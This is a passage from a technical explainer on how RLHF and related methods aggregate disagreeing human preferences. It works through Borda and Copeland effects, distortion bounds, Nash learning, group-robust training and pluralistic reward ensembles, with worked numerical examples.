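Many developers have several annotators judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule. P(y ≻ y′) becomes 1 or 0, so training ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. X beats both Y and Z by six to four and now comes first. A six-to-four majority counts as much as a unanimous vote of ten, and the four annotators who put X last no longer affect the labels.

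Neither version can represent a majority cycle. In the three-person cycle described earlier, two thirds prefer A to B, and fitting that share exactly requires A's reward to exceed B's by ln 2, or about 0.69. B's reward must likewise exceed C's by 0.69, and C's must exceed A's by 0.69. But reward differences around a loop must sum to zero, and these sum to 2.08. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the problem remains even if the model's internal description of each response loses no information. The problem comes from scoring each response with a single number, which is one reason for methods such as Nash learning that use the pairwise preferences directly.

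### How optimisation sharpens the result

Developers then train the language model against these rewards, subject to the KL penalty. If this training reaches its optimum, the probability of response y is proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)),

where π₀ is the original model and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Responses with higher Borda scores gain more relative to where they started, but a response that the original model almost never wrote may still be rare.

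Because the reward is in the exponent, small differences in reward can have large effects on how often the model gives each answer. In the college example, suppose there are two candidate answers, with and without the Pell Grant information, and the original model writes each half the time. If 80% of annotators prefer the answer without it, the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the trained chatbot mentions the grant 20% of the time, matching the share of annotators who want it. With the same annotator preferences, this falls to 6% at β = 2 and 0.1% at β = 5. Researchers call this loss of variety preference collapse.

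### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose that seven of the ten annotators, rather than six, rank the political answers X-Y-Z, and three rank them Y-Z-X. X wins 70% of its comparisons and Y wins 65%, so X gets the higher reward. Now add Z′, a paraphrase of Z. Annotators split evenly between Z and Z′, and rank Z′ against X and Y just as they rank Z. X still wins 70% of its comparisons, but Y beats both Z and Z′ every time, so its win rate rises to 77%. Y now gets the higher reward, although no annotator has changed their mind about X or Y.

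This matters for language models because the candidates usually come from a model that writes the same few answers in many different words. The number of paraphrases depends more on how developers sampled the candidates than on what people want.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a method as robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes any other reward. They prove that standard training is not robust in this sense. They fix this by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other candidate, and multiplying the loss for each pair by both responses' weights.

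For example, let the space be a square with sides of length 1, and put candidates at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1), the first two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025, so together they count for 0.42, not much more than the original's earlier 0.375. With these weights, training ranks responses by a weighted win rate, and beating two near-copies counts about as much as beating one response.

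In a test, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance, but after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions, those about art ranked highest. When training used the weights, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the average rewards. The test used simulated annotators and was built to show the problem, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not establish how common such duplicates are in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, whereas a real dataset may use each response only once.

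The repair also depends on a measure of similarity that somebody has to choose. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" might be close under that measure even though annotators feel very differently about them. The guarantee doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that preferences change only gradually with distance. Voting over the space of policies had a similar weakness, since duplicating an action changed the winner.

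### Overruling a unanimous preference

If each response can have its own reward, training gives y a higher reward than y′ whenever everyone prefers y to y′. Anyone who prefers y′ to a third response also prefers y to it, so y does at least as well as y′ against every other response and wins their direct comparison.

In practice, a reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates rewards from features that many responses share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that even when every annotator prefers one response to another, training can give the preferred response the lower reward.

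In a small example, three annotators compare four responses that differ in detail and clarity. All three gain half a point of utility from each unit of clarity. Two gain a point from each unit of detail, and the third loses a point.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | Utility to two annotators | Utility to the third | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 60 | 10 | 65 | −55 | 1.023 |
| L | 40 | 40 | 60 | −20 | 0.766 |
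| M | 10 | 10 | 15 | −5 | **0.191** |
| N | 9 | 13 | 15.5 | −2.5 | **0.182** |

All three annotators prefer N to M, but M gets the higher reward. If each annotator judges every pair once, the loss is lowest with a weight of about 0.0166 on detail and 0.0025 on clarity. N has 3 more units of clarity than M and 1 less of detail, so N would get the higher reward only if the clarity weight were more than a third of the detail weight.

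The clarity weight is so low mainly because of the comparison between K and L. Two annotators slightly prefer K, which has more detail but is much less clear. The data don't record how strong each preference is, so training treats this one like any other two-to-one majority. A higher clarity weight would fit this comparison worse. It would also barely improve the fit on M and N, whose features are so similar that the predicted split stays close to even whichever ranks first.

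If annotators never disagreed, training could scale up all the rewards until every comparison came out right. Disagreement prevents this, because a large reward gap in either direction adds a large loss for the annotators who chose the lower-scored response. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* compares the effect to a limited budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

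Ge and colleagues' proof covers a broad class of convex losses, not just Bradley-Terry. Taking majority labels first doesn't help, since any rule that uses only majority preferences and produces a linear reward can fail in the same way. They propose a different rule that requires the reward to respect unanimous preferences, then follows the Copeland ranking as far as a linear reward allows.

More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms*, Hollender and Kraiczy show that the same failure occurs with polynomials of any fixed degree and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models, can also fail if the features are fixed.

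Changing the data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if annotators don't all have the same preferences, the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, and the two responses in every pair are the same distance apart. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting or new comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead adds a separate adjustment to each response's reward and requires the adjusted rewards to respect every unanimous preference. This works for responses in the dataset but gives no direct guarantee for new ones.

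How much this matters depends on who the voters are. Thousands of annotators will rarely be unanimous, but unanimity is much more likely if the voters are three or four written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A response could then get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. These results prove that such failures are possible, but they don't measure how often trained models have them.

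### The random-annotator equivalence

Wojtowicz and colleagues give a seemingly different account of the same training. They prove that the trained model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a system that answers each query by picking an annotator at random and making that person's choice. The result requires utilities and rewards to be weighted sums of the same features, and the mix of queries to be the same in training and in use.

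The proof starts from the same condition as the Borda result. As before, α_z is the difference in features between the two responses to query z, and P_z is the model's probability of choosing the first. μ_z is the share of annotators who choose the first. When the loss is at its minimum, the average of (P_z − μ_z)α_z over all queries is zero. Replacing P_z with μ_z therefore doesn't change the model's impact, which is the average of (P_z − ½)α_z, so it doesn't change anyone's welfare either.

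The Borda equation is the special case in which every response has a feature of its own. We can see this with the original six-to-four split over X, Y and Z, if all three pairs are equally common:

| Choice | Random annotator | Model using the learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

The two systems behave differently on every pair, but under both systems X wins 60% of its comparisons, Y wins 70% and Z wins 20%. Each response therefore appears as often overall under one system as under the other, and each person's average welfare is the same under both.

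The two results are compatible because the Borda result is about the order of the rewards, whereas the random-annotator result is about the average effect of a model that samples its choices with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Such a model still chooses X quite often, while a model that always chose the response with the highest reward would choose Y whenever it was available. In the college example, β = 1 gives the random annotator's 20%, and stronger optimisation moves the chatbot towards never mentioning the grant. The random-annotator description is therefore less accurate for heavily optimised models, and it also fails if users ask a different mix of questions from that in the training data.

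### Who sets the weights

In the random-annotator description, an annotator's weight on a query is their chance of being drawn, which equals their share of the labels for that query. Someone who labels twice as many comparisons as another annotator has twice the weight, and people outside the pool have none. If a company sends all its medical questions to doctors, patients have no say in how the chatbot answers those questions, even if they label many others. Whoever recruits the annotators and assigns their work therefore sets the weights, intentionally or not.

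The mix of comparisons in the pool also affects how much weight each goal gets. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. If developers pool the two kinds of comparison without labelling them, the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness depends partly on how many of each they collected. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. A wide range reveals a conflict that a single score would hide, but someone still has to decide how to resolve it.

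These weights can change the result a great deal. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF could reproduce any weighted average of the annotators' preferences, including the utilitarian one, if a developer could choose how much each annotator counts on each query. But to calculate the right weights, the developer would already need to know each annotator's preferences, and pooling the comparisons discards the record of who made them.

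## How much welfare is lost when only comparisons are known

A comparison shows which response a person prefers, but not by how much. Doubling Chloe's returns, for example, changes the option with the highest total from A to C, but it changes none of the answers if Ana, Ben and Chloe always choose the option they prefer. No rule that uses only those answers can pick the option with the highest total in both cases.

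Real people are not perfectly consistent, and the Bradley-Terry model treats their consistency as a measure of how strongly they feel. Under this model, repeated answers from each person to the same question would be enough to estimate that strength, but a typical dataset pools single answers from many people. It shows only the average choice frequency, which can be the same for very different populations.

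For example, suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. About 19% of people get 1 from response F and nothing from response G. The other 81% get 0.1 from G and nothing from F. The first group chooses F 99% of the time, while the second chooses G only 61% of the time, so each response wins half the comparisons. The result would be the same if everyone were indifferent, but the average utility of F is 0.19 and that of G is 0.08.

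This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A utility gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 61%. A gap ten times as large raises it to 99%, an increase only about four times as large. Many weak preferences can therefore cancel out a few strong ones that matter more in total. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem arises whenever choice frequencies are not linear in utility differences.

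### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a rule achieves. They assume unlimited comparisons, utilities between 0 and 1, and people who choose y over y′ with probability σ(λ(u(y) − u(y′))), where λ is the sharpness of choice. At λ = 0 everyone answers at random, and as λ grows people more reliably choose the response they value more. The 99% in the example corresponds to λ = ln 99, or about 4.6.

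To see why some loss is unavoidable, add 98 more responses that everyone values exactly as they value G. All pairs now split evenly, so the data contain no clue about which of the 100 responses is F. A rule can do no better than pick at random, which gives an average utility of about 0.082. Always choosing F would give 0.187, or 2.3 times as much. With more responses and weaker majority preferences, the ratio approaches

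λ/(4p − 2), where p = σ(λ).

Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee lower distortion than this if each person makes one comparison. When choices are sharp, the bound is about λ/2.

RLHF does worse in this setting. Without a KL penalty, it chooses the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of the bound above. For large λ, the distortion is at least about λ, so it grows between linearly and quadratically. The same results hold for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the lower bound exactly.

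| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Sharpness λ | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

A distortion of 2.34 means that the rule always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. This is much better than earlier results for voters who never make mistakes. With such voters, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even for rules that use lotteries, and the Borda count has unbounded distortion. The 2.34 figure does not depend on the number of options, because noisy choices reveal something about the strength of preferences.

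However, the improvement depends on everyone having the same λ, so the bound no longer applies if some annotators are more careless than others.

### RLHF with a KL penalty

The KL penalty can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with λ. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, here called S, T and W. Suppose λ is again 4.6. For 96% of people, W is worth 1, S is worth 0.22 and T is worth 0. For the other 4%, T is worth 1 and both S and W are worth 0.

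Suppose that nearly all the comparisons include W. W beats both S and T about 95% of the time, but T wins 4.9% of its comparisons with W, while S wins 4.6%. RLHF therefore gives T a higher reward than S. If the original model almost never writes W, the penalty keeps W rare during training, and the model learns to write T instead of S. Yet the average utility of S is 0.21, about five times that of T, and 70% of people would prefer S in a direct comparison. At λ = 10, the same construction makes S about 640 times as good as T.

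This result is less damaging to RLHF than it first appeared. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) analyses RLHF with a limit on how extreme the rewards can be. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and the responses that the original model writes. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as λB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the original model's output. If the frequencies match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of the model's own responses instead of reusing comparisons of another model's.

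The results so far assume that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. If they don't, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any λ. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' comparisons. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws. Its rankings may still be right, but the theorem means they have no general guarantee.

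### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning avoids reducing people's comparisons to one score per response. It builds on the maximal lottery, which can be explained as a game. Two players each choose a response, possibly at random, and the population votes between the two responses. The winner gains the majority margin, and the loser loses the same amount. Because the game is zero-sum and both players have the same options, neither can expect to win if both play well. A maximal lottery is a strategy that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does.

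The 23 voters from the first section make a good example, because three voting rules gave them three different winners. A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of playing A, B and C. The lottery should break even against each option:

- Against A, it gains 7 when it plays C and loses 1 when it plays B, so 7c = b.
- Against B, it gains 1 when it plays A and loses 3 when it plays C, so a = 3c.
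- Against C, it gains 3 when it plays B and loses 7 when it plays A, so 3b = 7a.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is a = 3/11, b = 7/11 and c = 1/11. B gets the highest probability because its only defeat is by a single vote. C gets the lowest, even though its win over A is the biggest, because an opponent rarely has reason to play A. If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery always chooses it.

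In Nash learning, the players are policies. Each policy's payoff is how often people prefer its responses to the other's, and a KL penalty can apply to both players. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that, without a penalty, the solution wins at least half its comparisons against any other single-output model.

The distortion bound follows from this property. Let U be the average utility of the Nash policy and U* that of the best policy. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is λ/4, and a utility gap of 1 raises the choice probability by p − ½. Gölz and colleagues use this to show that the Nash policy's win rate against the best policy exceeds one half by at most (λ/4)U − (p − ½)U*. Its win rate is at least one half, so this quantity cannot be negative, and U*/U is at most λ/(4p − 2). The argument doesn't depend on how developers choose the pairs, and it also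 works with a KL penalty if the Nash policy is compared only with policies that are no further from the original model than it is.

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to write out the whole game, so developers use self-play. The model writes responses, a copy or earlier version of it writes rival responses, and a preference model predicts which ones people would choose. Training then makes the winning responses more likely. If the opponent is always the latest version, training can cycle. In the example, a model that writes A learns to write C, then B, then A again. Averaging the policies from different rounds can solve this, and a KL penalty also helps by giving the game a unique solution.

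Maximal lotteries also handle duplicated responses somewhat better than the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies do not affect the result of maximal lotteries, but near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### Average utility and minorities

A good guarantee for average utility doesn't protect minorities. Option A beats both alternatives by majority vote among Ana, Ben and Chloe, so Nash learning would always choose A and leave Chloe with nothing. In the earlier political example, it would always choose the majority's favourite, X, instead of the compromise, Y.

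In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured how training on comparisons affected different groups, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured welfare on ratings not used in training. For each of six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise, they calculated distortion by comparing the group's welfare with its welfare under the best single lottery for that group. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning, compared with 1.12 for a lottery that gave every coffee the same chance. Training raised the population's average welfare but lowered average welfare for several groups.

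Their own method reduced the figure to 1.08. It keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mix of their groups' lotteries. In theory it can match the best possible distortion bound in every group at once, and it does even better in groups whose members share a favourite. However, developers must name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the equal lottery, which often chose factually wrong answers. The equal lottery, which involves no training, is therefore not a generally safe choice for minorities.

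These experiments also show how far worst-case bounds can be from typical results. The simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, which made both λ and the theoretical bound infinite. But Nash learning never came close to losing most of the achievable welfare. The bounds are useful for comparing methods and finding ways those methods can fail, but they don't predict how much welfare a particular chatbot will lose.

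### Asking each person for more

Having only one comparison per person is an even bigger problem for egalitarian or Nash welfare than for the sum of utilities. If two responses each win half the time, everyone might be indifferent between them, or half the population might strongly prefer one and half the other. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off needs to distinguish these cases, but the comparisons look the same in both.

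Asking each person two comparisons can help to distinguish indifference from strong preferences. If people see the same pair twice and choose afresh each time, their two answers agree half the time if they are indifferent, and 98% of the time if they choose their favourite 99% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how different types of preference are distributed in the population, so a designer can then maximise any welfare function.

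But the second comparison is of little use if developers pool the data as usual. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds for any rule, including RLHF and Nash learning, that rarely chooses a response that loses every majority contest. In the example with 100 responses, a tiny change in preferences would make F lose narrowly to every other response, even though its average utility is more than twice theirs. To choose F, a rule would have to overrule every majority and use the record of which answers came from the same person.

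Another option is to show people three responses and ask for the best one. Under suitable assumptions, this also provides essentially all the information missing from pairwise choices. Response times are easier to collect because software can record them automatically. People often decide faster when they feel strongly, but a slow answer might also mean that the response was long or the annotator was distracted. Halpern and colleagues emphasise that these approaches rely on different assumptions about how people choose, so a developer would need to test those assumptions before trusting the results.

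### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* keeps the same data but makes a stronger assumption about people, namely that their utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For everyone who likes a response much more than average, someone else likes it correspondingly less. Strong and weak preferences then no longer fall systematically on opposite sides, so the response that wins most comparisons in a pair also has the higher average utility.

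The method replaces the usual training loss because that loss gives less weight to people with firm preferences. The new loss depends only on whether the reward ranks the chosen response first, not on the size of the reward gap. When differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the usual loss weights each person in proportion to the average variance of their choices. For a single pair, that variance is 0.24 for someone who chooses one response 60% of the time and 0.01 for someone who chooses it 99% of the time.

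The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people based on long surveys of real Americans. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate the true average preferences. The angle between the learned and true preferences fell from 63° with standard training to 41° with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs on which the two disagreed fell from about 12% or 13% to 8%. The simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the estimator tolerated some departure from its assumption of symmetry. It also outperformed a method that sorted annotators into two, three or five groups, even though that method used data on who made each comparison.

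The sign estimator is less reliable when a minority cares far more than the majority. When there are only two responses, it follows the majority as standard training does, so in the college example it would also leave out the Pell Grant information. Its theoretical error also shrinks slowly, and halving it takes eight times as much data.

### Choosing whom to ask

Developers often let a language model predict people's choices and pay for human labels on only some of the comparisons. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies whom to ask when the budget is limited. It gives each person a score for how accurately the training labels represent their preferences (1 minus the average squared error), then applies a welfare function to these scores. Welfare here measures how accurately the data represent people's preferences, not how much people benefit from the chatbot's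 answers.

Their method uses several other language models to estimate where the first model's predictions are likely to be wrong. It then repeatedly selects the comparison with the largest expected gain in welfare. That gain depends on how much error a human label would remove, how much priority the developer gives the person, and how poorly the existing labels represent them. Ding and colleagues prove that choosing comparisons one at a time like this maximises the estimated welfare for a given budget without searching all possible combinations.

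The tests of the method used collections of fictional people and simulated human answers by revealing existing labels. These are the scores, in per cent, for the African collection with 20% of the comparisons labelled. The priority group is a random tenth of the people.

| How comparisons were chosen | Average | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
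| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By welfare gain, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By welfare gain, extra weight for the priority group and the poorly represented | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The extra weight clearly helps the priority group and leaves everyone else slightly worse off. Without the additional concern for poorly represented people, doubling the priority group's weight would give that group, a tenth of the population, more than a third of the budget.

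Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels in four collections. With the extra weights, human labels for 20% of the comparisons gave 75% to 86% of the average improvement in predicting people's preferences that true labels for every comparison would have given. The best rival method gave 50% to 59%. The choice of welfare weights had little effect on the trained models. In the two collections where the researchers varied these weights, the models' scores for people seen in training changed by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the language model's mistakes rather than from weighting them by whom they affect.

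In a small human evaluation, 13 raters ranked responses from four models by how well they suited the fictional people. The method's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for the model trained on all the true labels. That last model came first more often than the method did, however (38% against 27%). The raters were judging on behalf of invented people, so it is unclear whether real users would notice the difference.

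## Modelling groups separately and sharing behaviour between them

Pooling people's comparisons resolves their disagreements before anyone has examined them. A developer can instead learn each group's preferences separately, or represent the population with several reward models, and then choose deliberately how to combine them. But the developer also has to decide which people to group together, and how to use several sets of preferences when a user expects one answer.

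### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed learning one reward function per group and training the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst.

Chakraborty and colleagues' case against a single reward starts from the fact that pooling averages people's choices. If a group supplies a share η of the comparisons, the pooled choice frequency for any pair differs from the group's own by (1 − η) times the gap between that group and everyone else. For example, suppose 10% of annotators choose the first response 90% of the time, and the rest choose it 30% of the time. The pooled frequency is 36%, which is 54 points from the minority's and 6 from the majority's. The researchers derive a lower bound on how much a group loses when a developer trains on the pooled data, and this bound rises as the group gets smaller and its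 preferences become more distinctive.

The impossibility result for pooling rules out less than its name suggests. As with welfare floors, the policy that maximises the lowest group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, is also optimal for some weighted average of the groups' rewards. Pooling fails because it uses the wrong weights.

The method first sorts annotators into a chosen number of groups, each with its own reward model. Each annotator joins the group whose model gives the highest joint probability to their choices. For example, if one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the products are 0.22 and 0.27, so the annotator joins the second group. The developer then retrains each model on its group's comparisons, sorts everyone again, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of policy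 training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

In the larger of two experiments, GPT-4 played 60 training users with two conflicting tastes, and the algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model beat the original on 50 prompts. These are the win rates, in per cent, for the first and second groups in three such pairs:

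| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, groups of equal size | One reward, first group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

Compared with the last column, the minority gains 10 to 15 points and the majority loses nothing. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering users from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points, and with 50 prompts the smaller gains could easily be chance.

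### Later tests

A small minority supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is likely to be poor. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the smaller of the original experiments, in which the majority wants positive film reviews and the minority wants short ones. They found that the method, which was meant to protect minorities, brought the minority close to parity only once it made up about 20% of the population.

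Their remedy is to learn a set of shared traits from everyone's data, and to use each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group gives to each trait. Zhong and colleagues' estimator relied on a similar idea. Here are the minority's average scores in two simulated tasks:

| Minority share | Film reviews: separate rewards | Film reviews: shared traits | Maths answers: separate rewards | Maths answers: shared traits |
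|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is tiny. In the maths task, separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared traits mostly reflected the majority.

Other follow-ups are harder to interpret. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report that separate reward models raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% for 60 artificial raters. But their single-reward baseline did worse than guessing, and they did not train a language model. *APPA* (2026) found that training on the lowest group's score made results fairly equal across groups, but the worst-off group scored higher under a method that adapted the groups' weights during training.

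The most useful evidence from real people concerns a different problem, choosing among finished models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses votes from public leaderboards, including LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), to find lotteries over language models that still perform well when some groups of voters are given more weight. On votes held back for testing, these lotteries raised the worst-off group's win rate, while the best-served groups did modestly worse.

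### Which group is worst off?

MaxMin-RLHF trains for the group with the lowest reward. Preference comparisons don't set the zero point of each group's reward, so which group is lowest can depend on an arbitrary constant.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing groups' losses. They adapt DPO to minimise the highest loss of any group. When the model predicts a group's choices badly, the algorithm gives that group more weight in later updates. The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses, so a constant added to every reward cancels out.

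But a high loss can also mean that a group's members disagree. If they split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a model that predicts that split exactly has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10. The algorithm would therefore keep favouring the first group even when its predictions for that group could not improve.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Gemma-2B, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the worst-served countries and narrowed the gap between countries. The prompt includes the user's group, so the model can answer differently for each country. Within each country, the preferred response was the most common survey answer, so Egyptians who gave a different answer had no more influence than a minority has under majority labels.

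One extreme group can also dictate the outcome. In the earlier case of the 99 and the one, treating the two sides as groups and maximising the minimum produces a coin toss. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative, and suggest a parameter that balances worst-group performance against average performance. This limits an extreme group's influence, but someone has to choose the parameter's value.

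Group boundaries affect the result even without an extremist. Suppose a designer puts Ana and Ben in one group and Chloe in another, and maximises the lower of the two groups' average returns. The best policy plays A 31% of the time and C 69%, and Chloe's expected return is 5.5. If the designer groups Chloe with Ana instead, the split becomes 40% A and 60% C, and Chloe's expected return falls to 4.8. Clustering people by their choices is less arbitrary than grouping them by nationality or age, but somebody still has to choose the number of clusters.

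### A mixture of viewpoints

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) don't use groups. They argue that people's preferences vary with context, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Their method learns several reward functions with weights that add up to 1, and the only requirement is that these functions disagree as often as people do. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward functions with about 70% of the weight should rank it higher. The collection is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between these two shares, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses, is at most ε.

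A small collection of reward functions is enough, however large the population. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers one response to another, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected average squared error over all pairs is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one sample must have an error no larger than that. If ε is 0.01, 25 reward functions are enough.

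This error is an average, so it can be low even when a small minority is left out. If 90% of people always disagree with the other 10%, a collection that leaves out the 10% still has an error of only 0.01. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration, which keeps out views that most people would strongly reject. But they measure extremity by how often a reward function disagrees with the population, so the measure may also flag a minority with reasonable views.

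Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable, even for one prompt and with exact data. If every pair has to match, a small collection may not exist. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to represent n people's rankings with k rankings. Their pairwise requirement is that if at least a fraction t/k of people prefer x to y, at least t of the k rankings must do so too. For any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, some sets of people's rankings make this impossible. It is always possible, however, to choose the k rankings so that if at least t/k of people put the same set of options at the top, in any order, at least t of the k rankings do the same.

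Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues build the collection one reward model at a time. They train the first model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, train the next on the remaining error, and then adjust all the weights. They tested collections of up to eight models on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with model-generated scores. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward, and the improvement tapered off at around six.

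The "single reward" in this comparison always predicts the majority's choice, so it has a squared error of 0.09 on a pair that splits 70 to 30. A Bradley-Terry model that predicted 70% would have no error on that pair, but the comparison did not include one. The experiment therefore shows that several fixed viewpoints represent disagreement better than one does, but not that they beat ordinary reward models.

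A set of reward functions can match the share of people who prefer each option in every pair and still misrepresent people's views. Ana and Ben rank the options A-B-C and Chloe ranks them C-B-A, so two thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Three equally weighted reward functions with the rankings A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B give exactly the same shares, so the two cases can't be distinguished using pairwise data. If the system picked one of these reward functions at random and followed it, it would choose B a third of the time, although B is nobody's favourite.

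### The core: influence in proportion to numbers

Maximising the minimum gives a group of one as much protection as a group of 99. The core instead scales each coalition's power by its size. Let Uᵢ(p) be person i's expected utility from a lottery p. A coalition S of the n people blocks p if some other lottery p′ satisfies

(|S|/n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every member, with a strict inequality for at least one. It is as if the coalition controlled the system for its share of the time and its members got nothing for the rest. The core is the set of lotteries that no coalition blocks. (The proportional veto core has a similar purpose but uses only rankings.)

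Chloe can block A on her own, because a third of 8 is more than the 0 she gets from A. Ana and Ben can block C together, because two thirds of their returns from A are 6.7 and 5.3, which are both more than the 4 each gets from C. B and the Nash lottery of about 40% A and 60% C are both in the core. In the case of the 99 and the one, if each side gets 1 from its favourite option and 0 from the other, the only lottery in the core follows the 99 with probability 99% and the one with probability 1%.

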